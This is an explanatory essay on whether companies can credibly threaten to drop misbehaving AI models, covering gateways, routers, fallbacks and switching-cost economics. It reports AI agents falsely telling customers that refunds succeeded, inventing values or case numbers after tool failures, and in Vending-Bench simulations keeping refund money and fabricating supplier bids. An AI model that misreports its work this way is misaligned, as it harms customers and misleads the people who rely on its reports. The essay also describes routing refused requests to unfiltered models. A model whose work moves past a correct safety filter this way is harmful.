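# Can customers credibly threaten to drop a misbehaving AI model? Multiple vendors, model routers and the limits of switching

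## Who can drop an AI model, and what that involves

Companies that use AI models in their work or products mostly rent them from the firms that make them, and many now have access to models from several competing makers. If a model deceives a customer or ignores instructions, the customer can switch to a competitor's model. Some writers on AI risk expect the prospect of losing customers to discourage misbehavior by AI models and their makers, much as it does for makers of ordinary products. How well this can work depends first on what dropping a model involves in practice and who can do it.

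Suppose an online retailer's customer-support agent runs on one company's model. An agent is a model that can use tools, and this one can look up orders, call the payment system and reply to customers. A customer asks for a refund. The agent calls the payment system and the refund fails, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. Weeks later, an accountant compares the chat logs with the payment records and finds dozens of similar cases, and the retailer starts to consider replacing the model.

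The retailer is invented, but the behaviour is well documented. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents told simulated customers with what the simulated company's database showed, across 9,876 conversations and eight models. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48 percent of the failed conversations ended with the agent falsely claiming success. One agent reported a $686 refund that was not in the database. The agents failed a little over a fifth of these tasks, so about one conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success.

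Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap shut down its support agent after it confirmed a price rise that was a typo. In April 2026 Facebook's support agent gave a customer a case number and, when he pressed it, wrote that it had made the number up. That admission is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent did it. Such errors can cost both customers and companies money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger.

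Misbehaviour here means a model acting against the instructions or interests of the company using it, for example by deceiving the company. Customers may also drop a model because of an outage, a price rise or a dispute over contract terms, but these do not count as misbehaviour.

Replacing the model may not be the right fix. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model (mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) look up a value with a tool rigged to return nothing usable. With a typical business prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" and returned a blacked-out value, 45.3 percent of the answers were dishonest: the model invented a value, passed on the useless one as if it were real, or gave a false excuse. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to declare whether the lookup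 had worked before it answered, cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10 percent to 0.87 percent. The study tested lookups, not refunds, but a retailer whose payment system returns "ok" for a failed refund might fix most of its problem in an afternoon without switching models. A new model would get the same misleading signal unless the retailer also changed the payment system.

### The companies and the software between them

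The retailer is the deployer, meaning the company or agency that builds a model into its own work or products. The provider is the company that makes the model or sells access to it. The EU's AI Act defines these roles differently, and under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the retailer would probably count as a provider too, because it puts an AI system into service under its own name. For switching, it matters that one company chooses the model and another controls it. Facebook's agent ran on a Llama model made by Facebook's parent company, Meta, so no outside customer was in a position to switch.

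The retailer's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API). It sends text in a fixed format and receives the model's output, and the provider charges for the amount of text. The model stays on the provider's computers or those of a cloud company that hosts it. Makers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy that the maker cannot take back.

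The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into a working agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The one-sentence fix that Sethi and colleagues found was a change to the harness.

Many deployers also connect the harness to providers through a gateway, software that offers a common interface to many companies' models. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* advertises access to more than 100 models. Real Python's *LiteLLM* explains that a deployer using a gateway can switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's by changing the model's name in the code, without rewriting every call. A router also selects the model for each request, perhaps a cheap one for a question about store opening hours and an expensive one for a disputed invoice. In a demonstration of one such product,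 Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek running in under 30 seconds, and concluded that routing turns models into "interchangeable commodities." Investors seem to take the idea seriously. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which is both a gateway and a router, for more than $8 billion.

The fallback model, which takes over when the first choice fails or is blocked, is the part of this machinery that looks most like an automatic penalty for bad conduct. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists its triggers as an input that is too long, a moderation flag, a rate limit and downtime. A false message about a refund that arrives on time and in the right format meets none of these conditions, so the gateway passes it along. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes more generally that other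 parts of a system can recover from an openly reported failure but not from a silent fabrication.

A person has to notice that the model has misbehaved. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a conversation from its outcome, which is the actual state of the database afterwards. Its sample test for a refund agent checks whether the refund's status is "processed." Having another model read the transcript is a poor substitute for that check. Advani tried five models as judges with a range of prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

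### Four things called "dropping" a model

Suppose the retailer's managers all agree to drop the model. They may still have quite different things in mind.

A customer that talks of dropping a model may mean sending individual requests to another one. A retailer, for example, can edit a rule in its router so that a rival's model starts handling questions about refunds the same day. The edit costs almost nothing, and the retailer can undo it the next day. The provider loses the revenue from those requests and may never learn why.

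Moving a whole task to another model takes more work. The retailer's refund desk relies on prompts written for the incumbent, the model now doing the work, as well as tool descriptions, tests and rules for when to call in a human. Before the retailer takes the incumbent off refunds for good, it has to find out whether the rival's model can handle all of that. Anthropic estimates that teams with good automated tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. That estimate is about upgrades to more powerful models, and a firm leaving a model because it misbehaved may not have a better one to move to. Moving refunds to the rival's model might also leave the incumbent writing the retailer's product descriptions.

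Ending the contract stops everything the retailer buys from that provider, including whatever worked well, and the provider's sales department would notice. But the retailer could end a contract and still use the same model through another seller, since several companies often serve the same model, as OpenRouter notes of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could also drop the model and keep the contract by moving from one Anthropic model to another. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may have no contract to end.

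Finally, the provider can retrain the model or withdraw it. Only this option affects every customer at once, and the retailer can ask for it but cannot do it. Results from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business, give some idea of how much behaviour can change between a provider's models. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then deliberately kept the money, according to BusinessDay. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception in a later version, which also did worse at the business. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described another new Claude model as a step back toward the earlier ones. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI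 Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record on the test while ignoring refunds and fabricating supplier bids.

All of this happened in a simulation, and the models cheated customers to pursue the goal their operator had set, so the situation is not quite the same as the retailer's problem. But Anthropic decided what each new version would be like, and its customers could only choose which available version to call.

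A deployer can reroute requests, move a task or end a contract, so its threat to drop a model is a threat to do one of these things. It hopes the vendor will respond by retraining the model.

### A spare model may not be a substitute

A deployer has redundancy once it has connected a second model, but it has substitutability only if that model can do the job with a tolerable loss. A gateway makes it easy to connect another model, so deployers can too readily assume that the second model can also replace the first.

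The sample code in OpenRouter's documentation shows how a fallback model can be connected without being an adequate replacement. It names the latest Claude Sonnet as the first choice and MythoMax L2 13B as the fallback, and its test question is "What is the meaning of life?", which either model can answer. But MythoMax is a small open-weight model from 2023, popular for writing fiction. A retailer that used it to handle refunds would have a working connection to a model poorly suited to the job.

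If one host of a model goes down, OpenRouter by default tries another host of the same model. It switches to a different model only if the customer has opted in, "because it changes which model answers." A second host is a good substitute during an outage, but it is useless against misbehaviour because it runs the same model.

Two strong models can also be poor substitutes for each other. In Advani's data, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A retailer that uses GPT-5.2 and keeps the Qwen model as a spare could switch in seconds, but might well end up telling more customers about refunds that were never issued. That isn't certain, because these figures are shares of failures, and a model that seldom fails can mislead fewer customers overall even if it reports most of its failures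 as successes. The same pair looks much more promising for a retailer that starts with the Qwen model. Substitutability depends on the task and the direction of the switch, so the number of connected models is a poor measure of it.

A deployer's ability to switch models can also weaken over time. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive with a business interest in the matter, compares AI models to databases. Any database can run standard SQL, a common query language, but companies that used Oracle's database wrote much of their business logic in a dialect that only Oracle's product could run. To leave, they had to rewrite decades of code. A harness that a deployer has tuned to one model for years could be similarly hard to move to another.

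### Whom the threat addresses

The retailer could be trying to influence the provider or the model, and these are very different audiences.

The provider is a company with revenue to lose and staff who read email from a customer's purchasing department. It can respond by retraining the model, helping to repair the harness, offering a discount or doing nothing.

The model has no revenue, and it can't see the retailer's contract negotiations while it handles a refund. It could take account of a threat only if its instructions or training data included that information. Even then, the model would need a relevant tendency, such as acting so as to stay in use, and would have to connect its conduct in this conversation with the chance of being replaced later. If the provider responds to the retailer's complaint by retraining the model, its behaviour may well improve, but as a result of the retraining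 rather than deterrence.

Theoretical work can treat models and their providers alike. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses strategic interactions between "different models or model providers," and in a game-theoretic model either one is simply a player with goals. The paper shows that a user can sometimes do as well with many differently misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI, roughly when some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own. The user in that setting gains by dealing with many AIs at once, not by threatening to drop one. The retailer has to know whether it is threatening the provider or the model, because a threat that might influence the provider's sales department may have no effect on the model.

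### The optimistic argument

The optimistic argument is that a deployer that has connected several rival models can replace any one of them, so its threat to drop a misbehaving model is believable. That threat would give the provider, or the model itself, a reason to behave.

In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the harm from alignment mistakes falls mostly on the organisations that make AI systems and the customers who use them, so both have good reason to monitor and test. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways*, an explainer that discusses Hanson's position, gives the example of a robot that stabs its owner, whose family can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time. The explainer objects that this works only while AI systems stay within the legal order, because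 customers could not switch away from a system that had dismantled the courts.

If the AI at the refund desk confirms a refund that was never issued, the shopper is the first to lose money. The retailer still has the money, so until complaints or a lawsuit arrive, it has less reason to look for the problem than Hanson assumes.

The optimistic argument requires three things. Switching must be possible, which takes a real substitute for the task in question. It must be worthwhile enough that the deployer would actually do it, which makes the threat credible. And the prospect of a switch must lead the provider or the model to act differently, which makes the threat effective. A retailer could have an excellent substitute and never switch. It could also move its whole refund desk to a rival without changing the behavior of a provider that has thousands of other customers.

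## When a threat to switch models is believable

The retailer's managers tell their provider that they will move the refund desk to a rival's model unless the false confirmations stop. The provider's sales staff can guess fairly well what the move would cost the retailer and what the retailer would gain. If the move would leave the retailer worse off, the sales staff can expect it to complain for a few weeks and then stay.

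Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a competitor's price cut. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour is in a weaker position, because if the employer refuses, the threat has already failed and a strike would only hurt the union. Schelling concluded that such a threat has no effect unless the threatener can visibly arrange its affairs so that it would want to follow through if refused.

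The retailer's threat resembles the shop's if switching models is cheap and the union's if switching is expensive. If it is expensive, the retailer can try some of the devices that Schelling described. It could stake its reputation by telling shoppers that it drops any model that invents refunds. It could write that promise into a contract with a third party, such as an insurer. Or it could give a compliance officer the power to remove the model and have another department pay for the migration, so that the cost doesn't deter the officer.

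A threat is also more believable if it is worded precisely. If the retailer threatens to leave over "unacceptable dishonesty", both companies will have an interest in agreeing that the dishonesty was just about acceptable. There is much less to argue about if the rule is that the refund desk moves when a weekly audit finds more than one confirmation in a thousand without a matching payment. Schelling gives an example of a threat that was too vague. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not worked out what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised anyone. A deployer that threatens to "send less work" to a provider has the same problem if its volume already varies from week to week.

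Schelling also recommended breaking a large threat into small ones. A recipient may not believe a threat to cut off all foreign aid, because doing so would hurt both sides badly, but a donor can easily cut a little for each misuse of funds. With a router, the retailer could easily move 5 percent of refund requests to a substitute model after one failed audit and another 5 percent after the next. But moving the first 5 percent requires most of the preparation for a complete move, because the retailer has to adapt and test the substitute before it handles any refunds.

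### Punishing one provider to impress the others

A deployer might accept a loss on one switch so that providers take its next threat seriously. The standard puzzle about this strategy is the chain-store paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978.

A chain has shops in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local business decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can start a price war, which costs both of them money, or share the market. The chain wants a reputation for price wars because that would keep competitors out. But in the twentieth town it has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone can work this out in advance, so a price war in the nineteenth town can't protect the twentieth, and the chain will share the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so no competitor has reason to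 fear a price war. Trockel (1986) notes that Selten himself found deterrence plausible, although his formal analysis did not support it.

Two papers from 1982 showed how such a threat could be believable. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If competitors think there is even a slight chance that this chain likes price wars, each price war makes them more cautious, so an ordinary chain may start one early to seem like the aggressive kind. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts likewise found that fighting one entrant at a loss can be profitable overall because it deters later ones.

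This works only if the deployer has future dealings in which the reputation will be useful, and if providers notice the punishment. A bank with dozens of AI tasks and several providers might qualify. The retailer, with one refund desk and one account among thousands, probably wouldn't. Providers also have to know why the customer left. If a company changes models every few months to save money, providers will learn very little from one more change.

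### When leaving pays for itself

A deployer doesn't need a reputation for toughness if switching is in its interest anyway. Whether it is depends on five quantities.

Let h_i be the harm, in dollars per month, that the deployer expects from the incumbent's misbehaviour, and h_s the harm it expects from the substitute's. Let g be the value it would lose each month because the substitute is worse at the job or costs more to run. T is the number of months for which the comparison will hold, and K is the one-off cost of switching. Staying costs h_i × T. Leaving costs (h_s + g) × T, plus K. Switching therefore pays when

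(h_i − h_s − g) × T > K.

Suppose false refund messages cost the retailer $60,000 a month. The substitute would cause $10,000 of similar harm a month and lose the retailer another $20,000 by handling ordinary requests less well. Switching would therefore save the retailer $30,000 a month, or $360,000 over a year. If the move costs $400,000, the retailer would lose $40,000 over that year by switching, so its threat is not believable.

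Now suppose that the retailer has a gateway and a ready-made set of tests, which cut the cost of switching to $100,000. The yearly gain is still $360,000, so the retailer would be $260,000 better off after the first year. This makes the threat credible, even though the incumbent model is just as bad as before.

Cheaper switching doesn't help if the substitute misbehaves nearly as much. If h_s is $45,000, the retailer would lose $5,000 a month by switching, so it should stay even if switching is free. The usual optimistic argument is weak here because gateways reduce K but not h_s. Whether rival models behave better is an empirical question.

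The inequality also gives the most harm the retailer would tolerate before switching, h_s + g + K/T. In the example, this is about $63,300 a month when switching costs $400,000 and about $38,300 when it costs $100,000. Even with free switching it is $30,000, three times the harm the substitute would do. A credible threat can limit misbehaviour, but the limit may be quite high if the incumbent is much better at its job.

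The value of T depends partly on the provider. If the provider promises a corrected version in three months and the retailer believes it, the benefit of leaving lasts only three months and totals $90,000, less than the $100,000 cost of moving. So a promise can be enough to make the retailer stay, whether or not the provider keeps it. If three months pass without a correction, the retailer can redo the calculation, and will presumably trust the provider's promises less.

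The retailer will also leave out harm that it doesn't bear. If shoppers who never complain bear three-quarters of the losses from false messages under either model, the retailer's h_i falls to $15,000 and its h_s to $2,500. The substitute's $20,000 disadvantage is then larger than the $12,500 difference in harm, so the retailer would be $7,500 a month worse off after switching, even if switching were free. A company can have excellent backup models and still have no financial reason to replace a model that mostly harms other people.

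A substitute can also be too good for the threat to work. If the rival's model would earn the retailer an extra $30,000 a month, g is minus $30,000. Even if the incumbent's misbehaviour fell to the substitute's level, the retailer would gain $360,000 over the year by moving, well above the $100,000 cost. The retailer should leave either way, so its threat gives the provider no particular reason to fix the false messages. In the original example, the retailer would want to keep the incumbent if it caused only $10,000 of harm a month, so the threat does depend on the incumbent's conduct.

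A deployer can make its threat credible by preparing to switch, because preparation changes what it will want to do later. But preparation costs money, and the deployer may never need it. If the retailer sees a one-in-five chance that its model will turn out this badly, the option to leave at a profit of $260,000 is worth about $52,000 in advance, or more if the threat also improves the provider's conduct. A retailer that had to spend the full $300,000 difference on its own gateway and tests would do better not to, at least for one refund desk. Sharing the gateway and tests across many tasks could make them worth the money.

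### Suppliers that invite a competitor

Switching costs give a firm market power over customers who are already locked in, an idea for which Paul Klemperer's work is the standard reference. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites that work alongside research on an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which sellers compete hard for new customers and then profit from the ones who can't easily leave. A buyer that expects this may refuse to sign up.

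A supplier sometimes has a reason to bring in its own competitor, a practice called second sourcing. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988), Farrell and Gallini consider a monopolist whose customers have to pay a setup cost before they can use its product. The monopolist would like to promise low prices for later years, but customers know it will be tempted to charge more once they have paid for the setup. Committing to future competition can increase the monopolist's profits if the setup costs are large, but it can usually do as well without the commitment if they are small. Andrea Shepard's 1987 work on licensing applies similar reasoning to quality: buyers may be more willing to adopt a new technology if they can get it from more than one producer.

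When an AI provider lets several cloud companies sell access to its model, customers get some of this reassurance about prices and outages, but not about misbehaviour. To protect itself against misbehaviour, a customer needs a different model, usually from a different company, and a provider has much less to gain from helping customers adopt a competitor's model.

Second sourcing can also have a drawback for the buyer. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* weighs the benefit of being able to turn to a new supplier later against the effect on the current supplier, which expects lower future profits and factors that in from the start. Similarly, an AI provider that expects to lose an account might put less engineering time into making its model work well for that customer. The retailer could then get slightly worse performance from its main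 model because it keeps a spare. It is hard to say how often this happens with AI providers.

### Economic models of the market for AI

The inequality holds the provider's conduct fixed. Economists have begun to model how providers would respond to customers' options, and their results are less encouraging than the optimistic argument suggests.

Burnat and Davidson set up a game between a provider and a deployer. The provider first decides how open its system will be to checking and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer sees both choices, adopts the system if it meets a fixed minimum standard of openness, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring costs money but makes it more likely that there will be evidence if something goes wrong. With evidence, a regulator can fine the provider and the deployer can recover a share of its losses. Burnat and Davidson assume that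 this share shrinks as switching becomes more expensive, according to the formula δ/(1 + s), where δ is the share without lock-in and s is the switching cost.

A locked-in deployer has less use for evidence, so it monitors less. The provider is then less likely to be fined and therefore spends less on prevention. It also does only the minimum on openness, since doing more would cost money and help the regulator catch it. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome "proxy compliance", where the provider's paperwork is in order but it prevents less harm than would be best for society.

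In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the probability of harm is 60 percent if the provider does nothing. It is 37 percent with a high switching cost (s = 9) and 27 percent with a low one (s = 1). Setting s to zero in the same equations still leaves the probability at about 21 percent. When they combine the low switching cost with strong independent audits, the probability falls to zero. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to any real market, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size.

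This model supports the optimistic argument less than it seems to, because it has only one provider and the deployer never leaves after adopting the system. The provider spends money on prevention only to avoid the fine, so if the fine is zero, it spends nothing, however cheap switching is. Cheap switching therefore makes the regulator more effective in this model, but losing customers plays no part in disciplining the provider.

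The model does show that the deployer has to find out what h_i is, which the inequality leaves out. Suppose the false messages really cost the retailer $90,000 a month. Leaving would then be worthwhile even at a switching cost of $400,000. But managers who assume that switching is too expensive may never order the audit they would need to discover this.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market where the provider pays to make an AI model safer but the companies using it suffer the accidents. One provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. It chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the main version of the analysis, the provider isn't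 liable for accidents and doesn't lose reputation over them, so it benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

The provider pays the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the value, because the two sides split the gains in bargaining. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition among the firms generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that is best for the industry.

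In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a case with several providers. A firm that fails to reach a deal with one provider can turn to a rival's model instead of doing without AI. This improves the firm's bargaining position and lowers the fee, but the amount the provider invests in safety stays the same.

In a made-up example, a travel agency gains $100,000 a year from a model and splits the gain equally with the provider, so the fee is $50,000 (ignoring the cost of running the model). Safety work that makes the model worth another $10,000 to the agency would raise the fee by $5,000. Then a rival makes an offer that would leave the agency with a gain of $60,000. Only the remaining $40,000 is now open to bargaining, so the fee drops to $20,000. The same safety work would still raise the fee by $5,000, so the agency gets a large discount but the provider's incentive to invest in safety doesn't change.

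The argument depends on the agency staying. If the rival's offer were worth $105,000, the provider would lose the agency unless it did the safety work, but the account would then bring in only $2,500 a year. Tsoy assumes that the arrangement remains profitable for everyone, which excludes the case where a threat to leave matters most. The extension also needs some obstacle to switching, because otherwise providers would undercut each other until none of them earned anything from serving customers. The model covers relatively minor errors that more training data can reduce. It excludes catastrophic risks, and it's not obvious that extra data would reduce deception by an agent in the same way.

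Even with these limits, Tsoy's result suggests that a credible threat may not get a deployer the outcome it wants. In the retailer's case, if switching costs $100,000, leaving is worth $260,000 over the year. A discount of just under $22,000 a month would cancel that out, so the provider could keep the account without changing the model, and the retailer would have no financial reason to object. A provider might believe the threat and still rather pay than fix the problem.

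Customers have more influence in a third model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) considers a provider that sells access to its AI model and also competes with its customers through its own application. The provider can gain by giving those customers slower or less reliable service than it gives itself. The more readily they leave, the smaller the gap in service, because the provider loses fees with each departure. Besanson notes that gateways may make leaving easier, while tools built around one AI model still tie some customers to it. But the analysis assumes that customers know the quality of the service before they decide whether to buy. A retailer may discover false refund messages only weeks after they went out, and a provider has less reason to fear losing customers who don't know that the service is poor.

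### Open-weight models that nobody switches to

Open-weight models seem to be a particularly strong alternative because a deployer can run one without any provider's permission. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) argues that these models limit what other providers can charge even if no customer ever adopts them. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. It also cites industry reports that Chinese providers have used DeepSeek's prices as a reference for their own since early 2025, including for users who never switched to DeepSeek.

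The reasoning is sound as far as price goes. In the travel agency example, the rival's offer lowered the fee even though the agency never accepted it. The evidence is weaker, because He and colleagues themselves describe engineering improvements that together could cut the cost of running models about tenfold, so prices might have fallen a long way without any pressure from DeepSeek. DeepSeek also had plenty of users, which makes it a poor test of whether a model can lower prices without being used. A more informative test would compare tasks that open-weight models do well with tasks they do badly. If prices fell further for the tasks they do well, while running costs fell equally for both, the availability of an alternative would be a better explanation.

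A threat to switch that works on price may not work on behaviour. A customer can compare two prices in a minute, and a provider that charges too much can lower its price the same day. A tendency to invent refunds takes longer to detect and to fix. The claim by He and colleagues concerns the ratio of price to quality, and their evidence doesn't cover deception. They also expect providers to make up for falling prices by keeping customers in other ways, such as stored memory that is hard to move. That would raise K even as the model's price fell.

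The inequality should also include the cost of running an open-weight model. A server that can run a mid-sized one costs about $15,000 a month, according to He and colleagues. If the retailer currently pays its provider $5,000 a month, the extra $10,000 raises g from $20,000 to $30,000. With the other figures unchanged, the yearly gain from leaving falls from $360,000 to $240,000, which is still enough to justify a $100,000 move.

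The retailer would also lose the benefit of its old provider's safety work. In Tsoy's model, firms that use an open-weight model have to do the additional safety training themselves, which generally lowers total investment in safety. If this raised the substitute's harm from $10,000 to $25,000 a month, the gain from switching would shrink to $60,000 a year and the threat would no longer be credible.

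Open-weight models have one advantage as a threat. The retailer can keep the exact copy it tested, so its estimate of h_s still applies to the model it would switch to. The maker of a rented substitute can change or withdraw it in the months between the test and the switch.

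## How one application can call rival models

In the retailer's calculation, a gateway and a ready-made set of tests cut the cost of switching from $400,000 to $100,000. The gateway saves money mostly by translating requests, because each large provider expects them in its own format.

Suppose a shopper asks where her refund is. The harness builds a request containing the retailer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. It sends the request and the name of a model to the gateway in a common format. The gateway finds the model's provider and converts the request to that provider's format. *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026) compares the four formats that most providers use. One of OpenAI's formats puts the standing instructions in the list of messages, while Anthropic's has a separate field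 for them. Google's format labels the model's earlier replies "model", where others use "assistant".

The gateway then adds the credentials, a secret key that identifies the account to charge, and sends the request to the provider. If the model needs the details of the order, it replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the order number. The gateway translates the reply into the common format. The harness runs the lookup and sends the result through the gateway in another request, so one question from a shopper can require several requests.

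Translating a request between formats takes very little time. Ding's converter needed less than a tenth of a millisecond for a typical request, while models take from a tenth of a second to more than ten seconds to answer. A common format also saves programming. If 80 providers each had their own format, translating directly between every pair would take 3,160 translators, but translating through a common format would take only 80. Far fewer translators are needed in practice, because most newer providers copy one of the four main formats.

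Deployers can run a gateway themselves or use a hosted one. The retailer can run LiteLLM on its own machines, with its own accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenRouter runs its gateway as a service and bills the customer directly. Cloudflare also offers a hosted gateway, and its *Fallbacks* describes how to name a backup model or provider for failed requests.

### What doesn't translate cleanly

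Ding argues that the main formats differ much more in layout than in meaning. In all ten of Ding's tests, translating between providers' formats preserved the messages, tool names and tool parameters. Ding acknowledges that ten tests is a small number. The tests also check only whether the data arrive intact, not whether the second model uses them sensibly.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory reach several providers' models through a gateway built on Ding's software. Its 13 trial versions revealed rare problems with tool calls, in assembling parameters that arrive in pieces. Such an error in a refund amount would cost somebody money.

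Many harnesses also need answers in a fixed structure, such as a form with an order number and a refund status, because other software will read them. OpenRouter can request either well-formed data in general or an exact match to a template, but not every model supports this. It can also repair malformed answers automatically. These features only help with form, so an answer can fit the template and still give the status as "refunded" when no money has been returned.

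If the chosen model doesn't support some setting in a request, OpenRouter drops the setting and sends the rest. Ding's converter also drops features that the second provider lacks, such as Anthropic's markers for reusing a stored prompt, but records a warning. The request still works, so the missing setting or feature is easy to overlook.

Hidden reasoning is harder to move between providers. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and some providers return this reasoning encrypted so that the harness can send it back on the next turn. Other providers can't decrypt it. According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, switching mid-conversation drops whatever the new provider can't read, although a readable summary survives in one of OpenAI's formats. The substitute then has to work from the visible conversation. If the incumbent has already told the shopper that her money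 is on its way, the substitute will see that claim in the history and may well repeat it.

Models also differ in how much text they can take in at once. A long dispute that fits within the incumbent's limit may exceed the substitute's, and LiteLLM checks the length in advance only if the deployer turns that check on. Deployers can list models with higher limits as backups for long conversations. But if the incumbent has the highest limit, none of the retailer's other connected models can replace it for the longest disputes.

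When a request is refused, the provider's safety filter may return an error or a reply marked as filtered, or the model may write that it can't help. LiteLLM converts the various filter errors into one kind and can send those requests to a separate list of backups. OpenRouter suggests trying an unfiltered model when a filtered one refuses. This is reasonable if the filter blocked a harmless request, such as a complaint about a set of kitchen knives. But if the filter was right, the fallback moves work from a model that followed its rules to one with fewer rules, which is roughly the opposite of what the optimistic argument needs.

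### How a fallback works

With the settings in one of LiteLLM's examples, a fallback goes like this:

1. The gateway sends the request to the first model and waits up to 10 seconds.
2. If no answer comes, or the provider returns an error, the gateway tries again, up to three more times.
3. Meanwhile it counts failures. After more than three failed calls within 30 seconds, it stops using that connection for 30 seconds, which LiteLLM calls a cooldown.
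4. It sends the request to the next model on the deployer's list, and then to the one after that if necessary.
5. If every model on the list fails, the harness gets an error message.
6. When the cooldown ends, the first model becomes available again and new requests go to it as before.

Four ten-second attempts to reach the first model would keep the shopper waiting 40 seconds before the second model received her question. A shorter time limit would reduce the wait in an outage, but it would also cut off models that reason for a long time. A model that is slow because it is carefully checking the payment record counts as a failure, just as a crashed one does. LiteLLM also warns deployers not to assume that a fallback can smoothly restart an answer after the customer has received part of it.

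LiteLLM's *Router* gives stricter defaults, which take a connection out of use for a minute after a single failure. LiteLLM can also run regular health checks and keep a failing connection out of use until it passes one. If a host has had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, OpenRouter moves it to the back of the queue.

Short removals make sense for outages, because many outages end quickly. But they are a trivial penalty, because the provider loses perhaps a minute of one customer's business. A false refund message doesn't trigger any of these steps. OpenRouter labels it "stop", the normal label for a finished answer, true or false, and tells customers to validate responses themselves when correctness matters. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (Kumar and Saminathan, 2026) tested LiteLLM's router in a configuration that didn't look at the content of prompts either.

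### Adding a penalty for misbehaviour

If the retailer wants the gateway to penalise false confirmations, it first needs a way to detect them. A fairly simple program could check most of the agent's messages against the payment records every night.

The retailer then has to find out which model wrote each false message. It is easy to blame the wrong model after a fallback, because the harness requested the incumbent but the substitute answered. LiteLLM's logs record both names, and OpenRouter returns the name of the model that answered with each reply. A retailer that ignored these records could punish the incumbent for messages the substitute wrote.

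Gateways already have the controls needed to impose the penalty. OpenRouter lets customers block a particular host, and gives the example of one caught serving an over-compressed version of a model. This penalizes poor quality, but a person has to notice the problem and change the setting. LiteLLM lets deployers replace its selection procedure with their own code. The retailer could write a rule that checks the nightly audit and sends no refund requests to any model with more than one false confirmation in a thousand. The rule would have to exclude the model until it passed a new test, because an ordinary 30-second cooldown would make the model available again before anyone had read the audit.

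The harness could also check the payment record before each message goes out and hold back any false confirmation. It would be safer to correct the message and count the failure against the model that wrote it than to treat it as an ordinary error and have another model redo the whole task. The first model may already have called the payment system, perhaps successfully on a second attempt, so the other model could issue a second refund.

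### How much uptime a second provider adds

Fallbacks are much better suited to outages. A provider that is available 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such providers have independent outages, both are down at once for 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let c be the fraction of time when a shared fault takes both providers down, and let u be the chance that a provider is down for its own reasons the rest of the time. At least one provider is then available for this fraction of the time:

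(1 − c)(1 − u²)

If 0.2 of each provider's 0.5 percentage points of downtime are shared, c is 0.002 and u is about 0.003. Availability is then about 99.8 percent, which means nearly 18 hours of downtime a year. The second provider still cuts the retailer's downtime by more than half, but the total is far more than the 13 minutes. A third provider with the same weakness would save less than five minutes a year, because almost all the remaining downtime comes from the shared fault.

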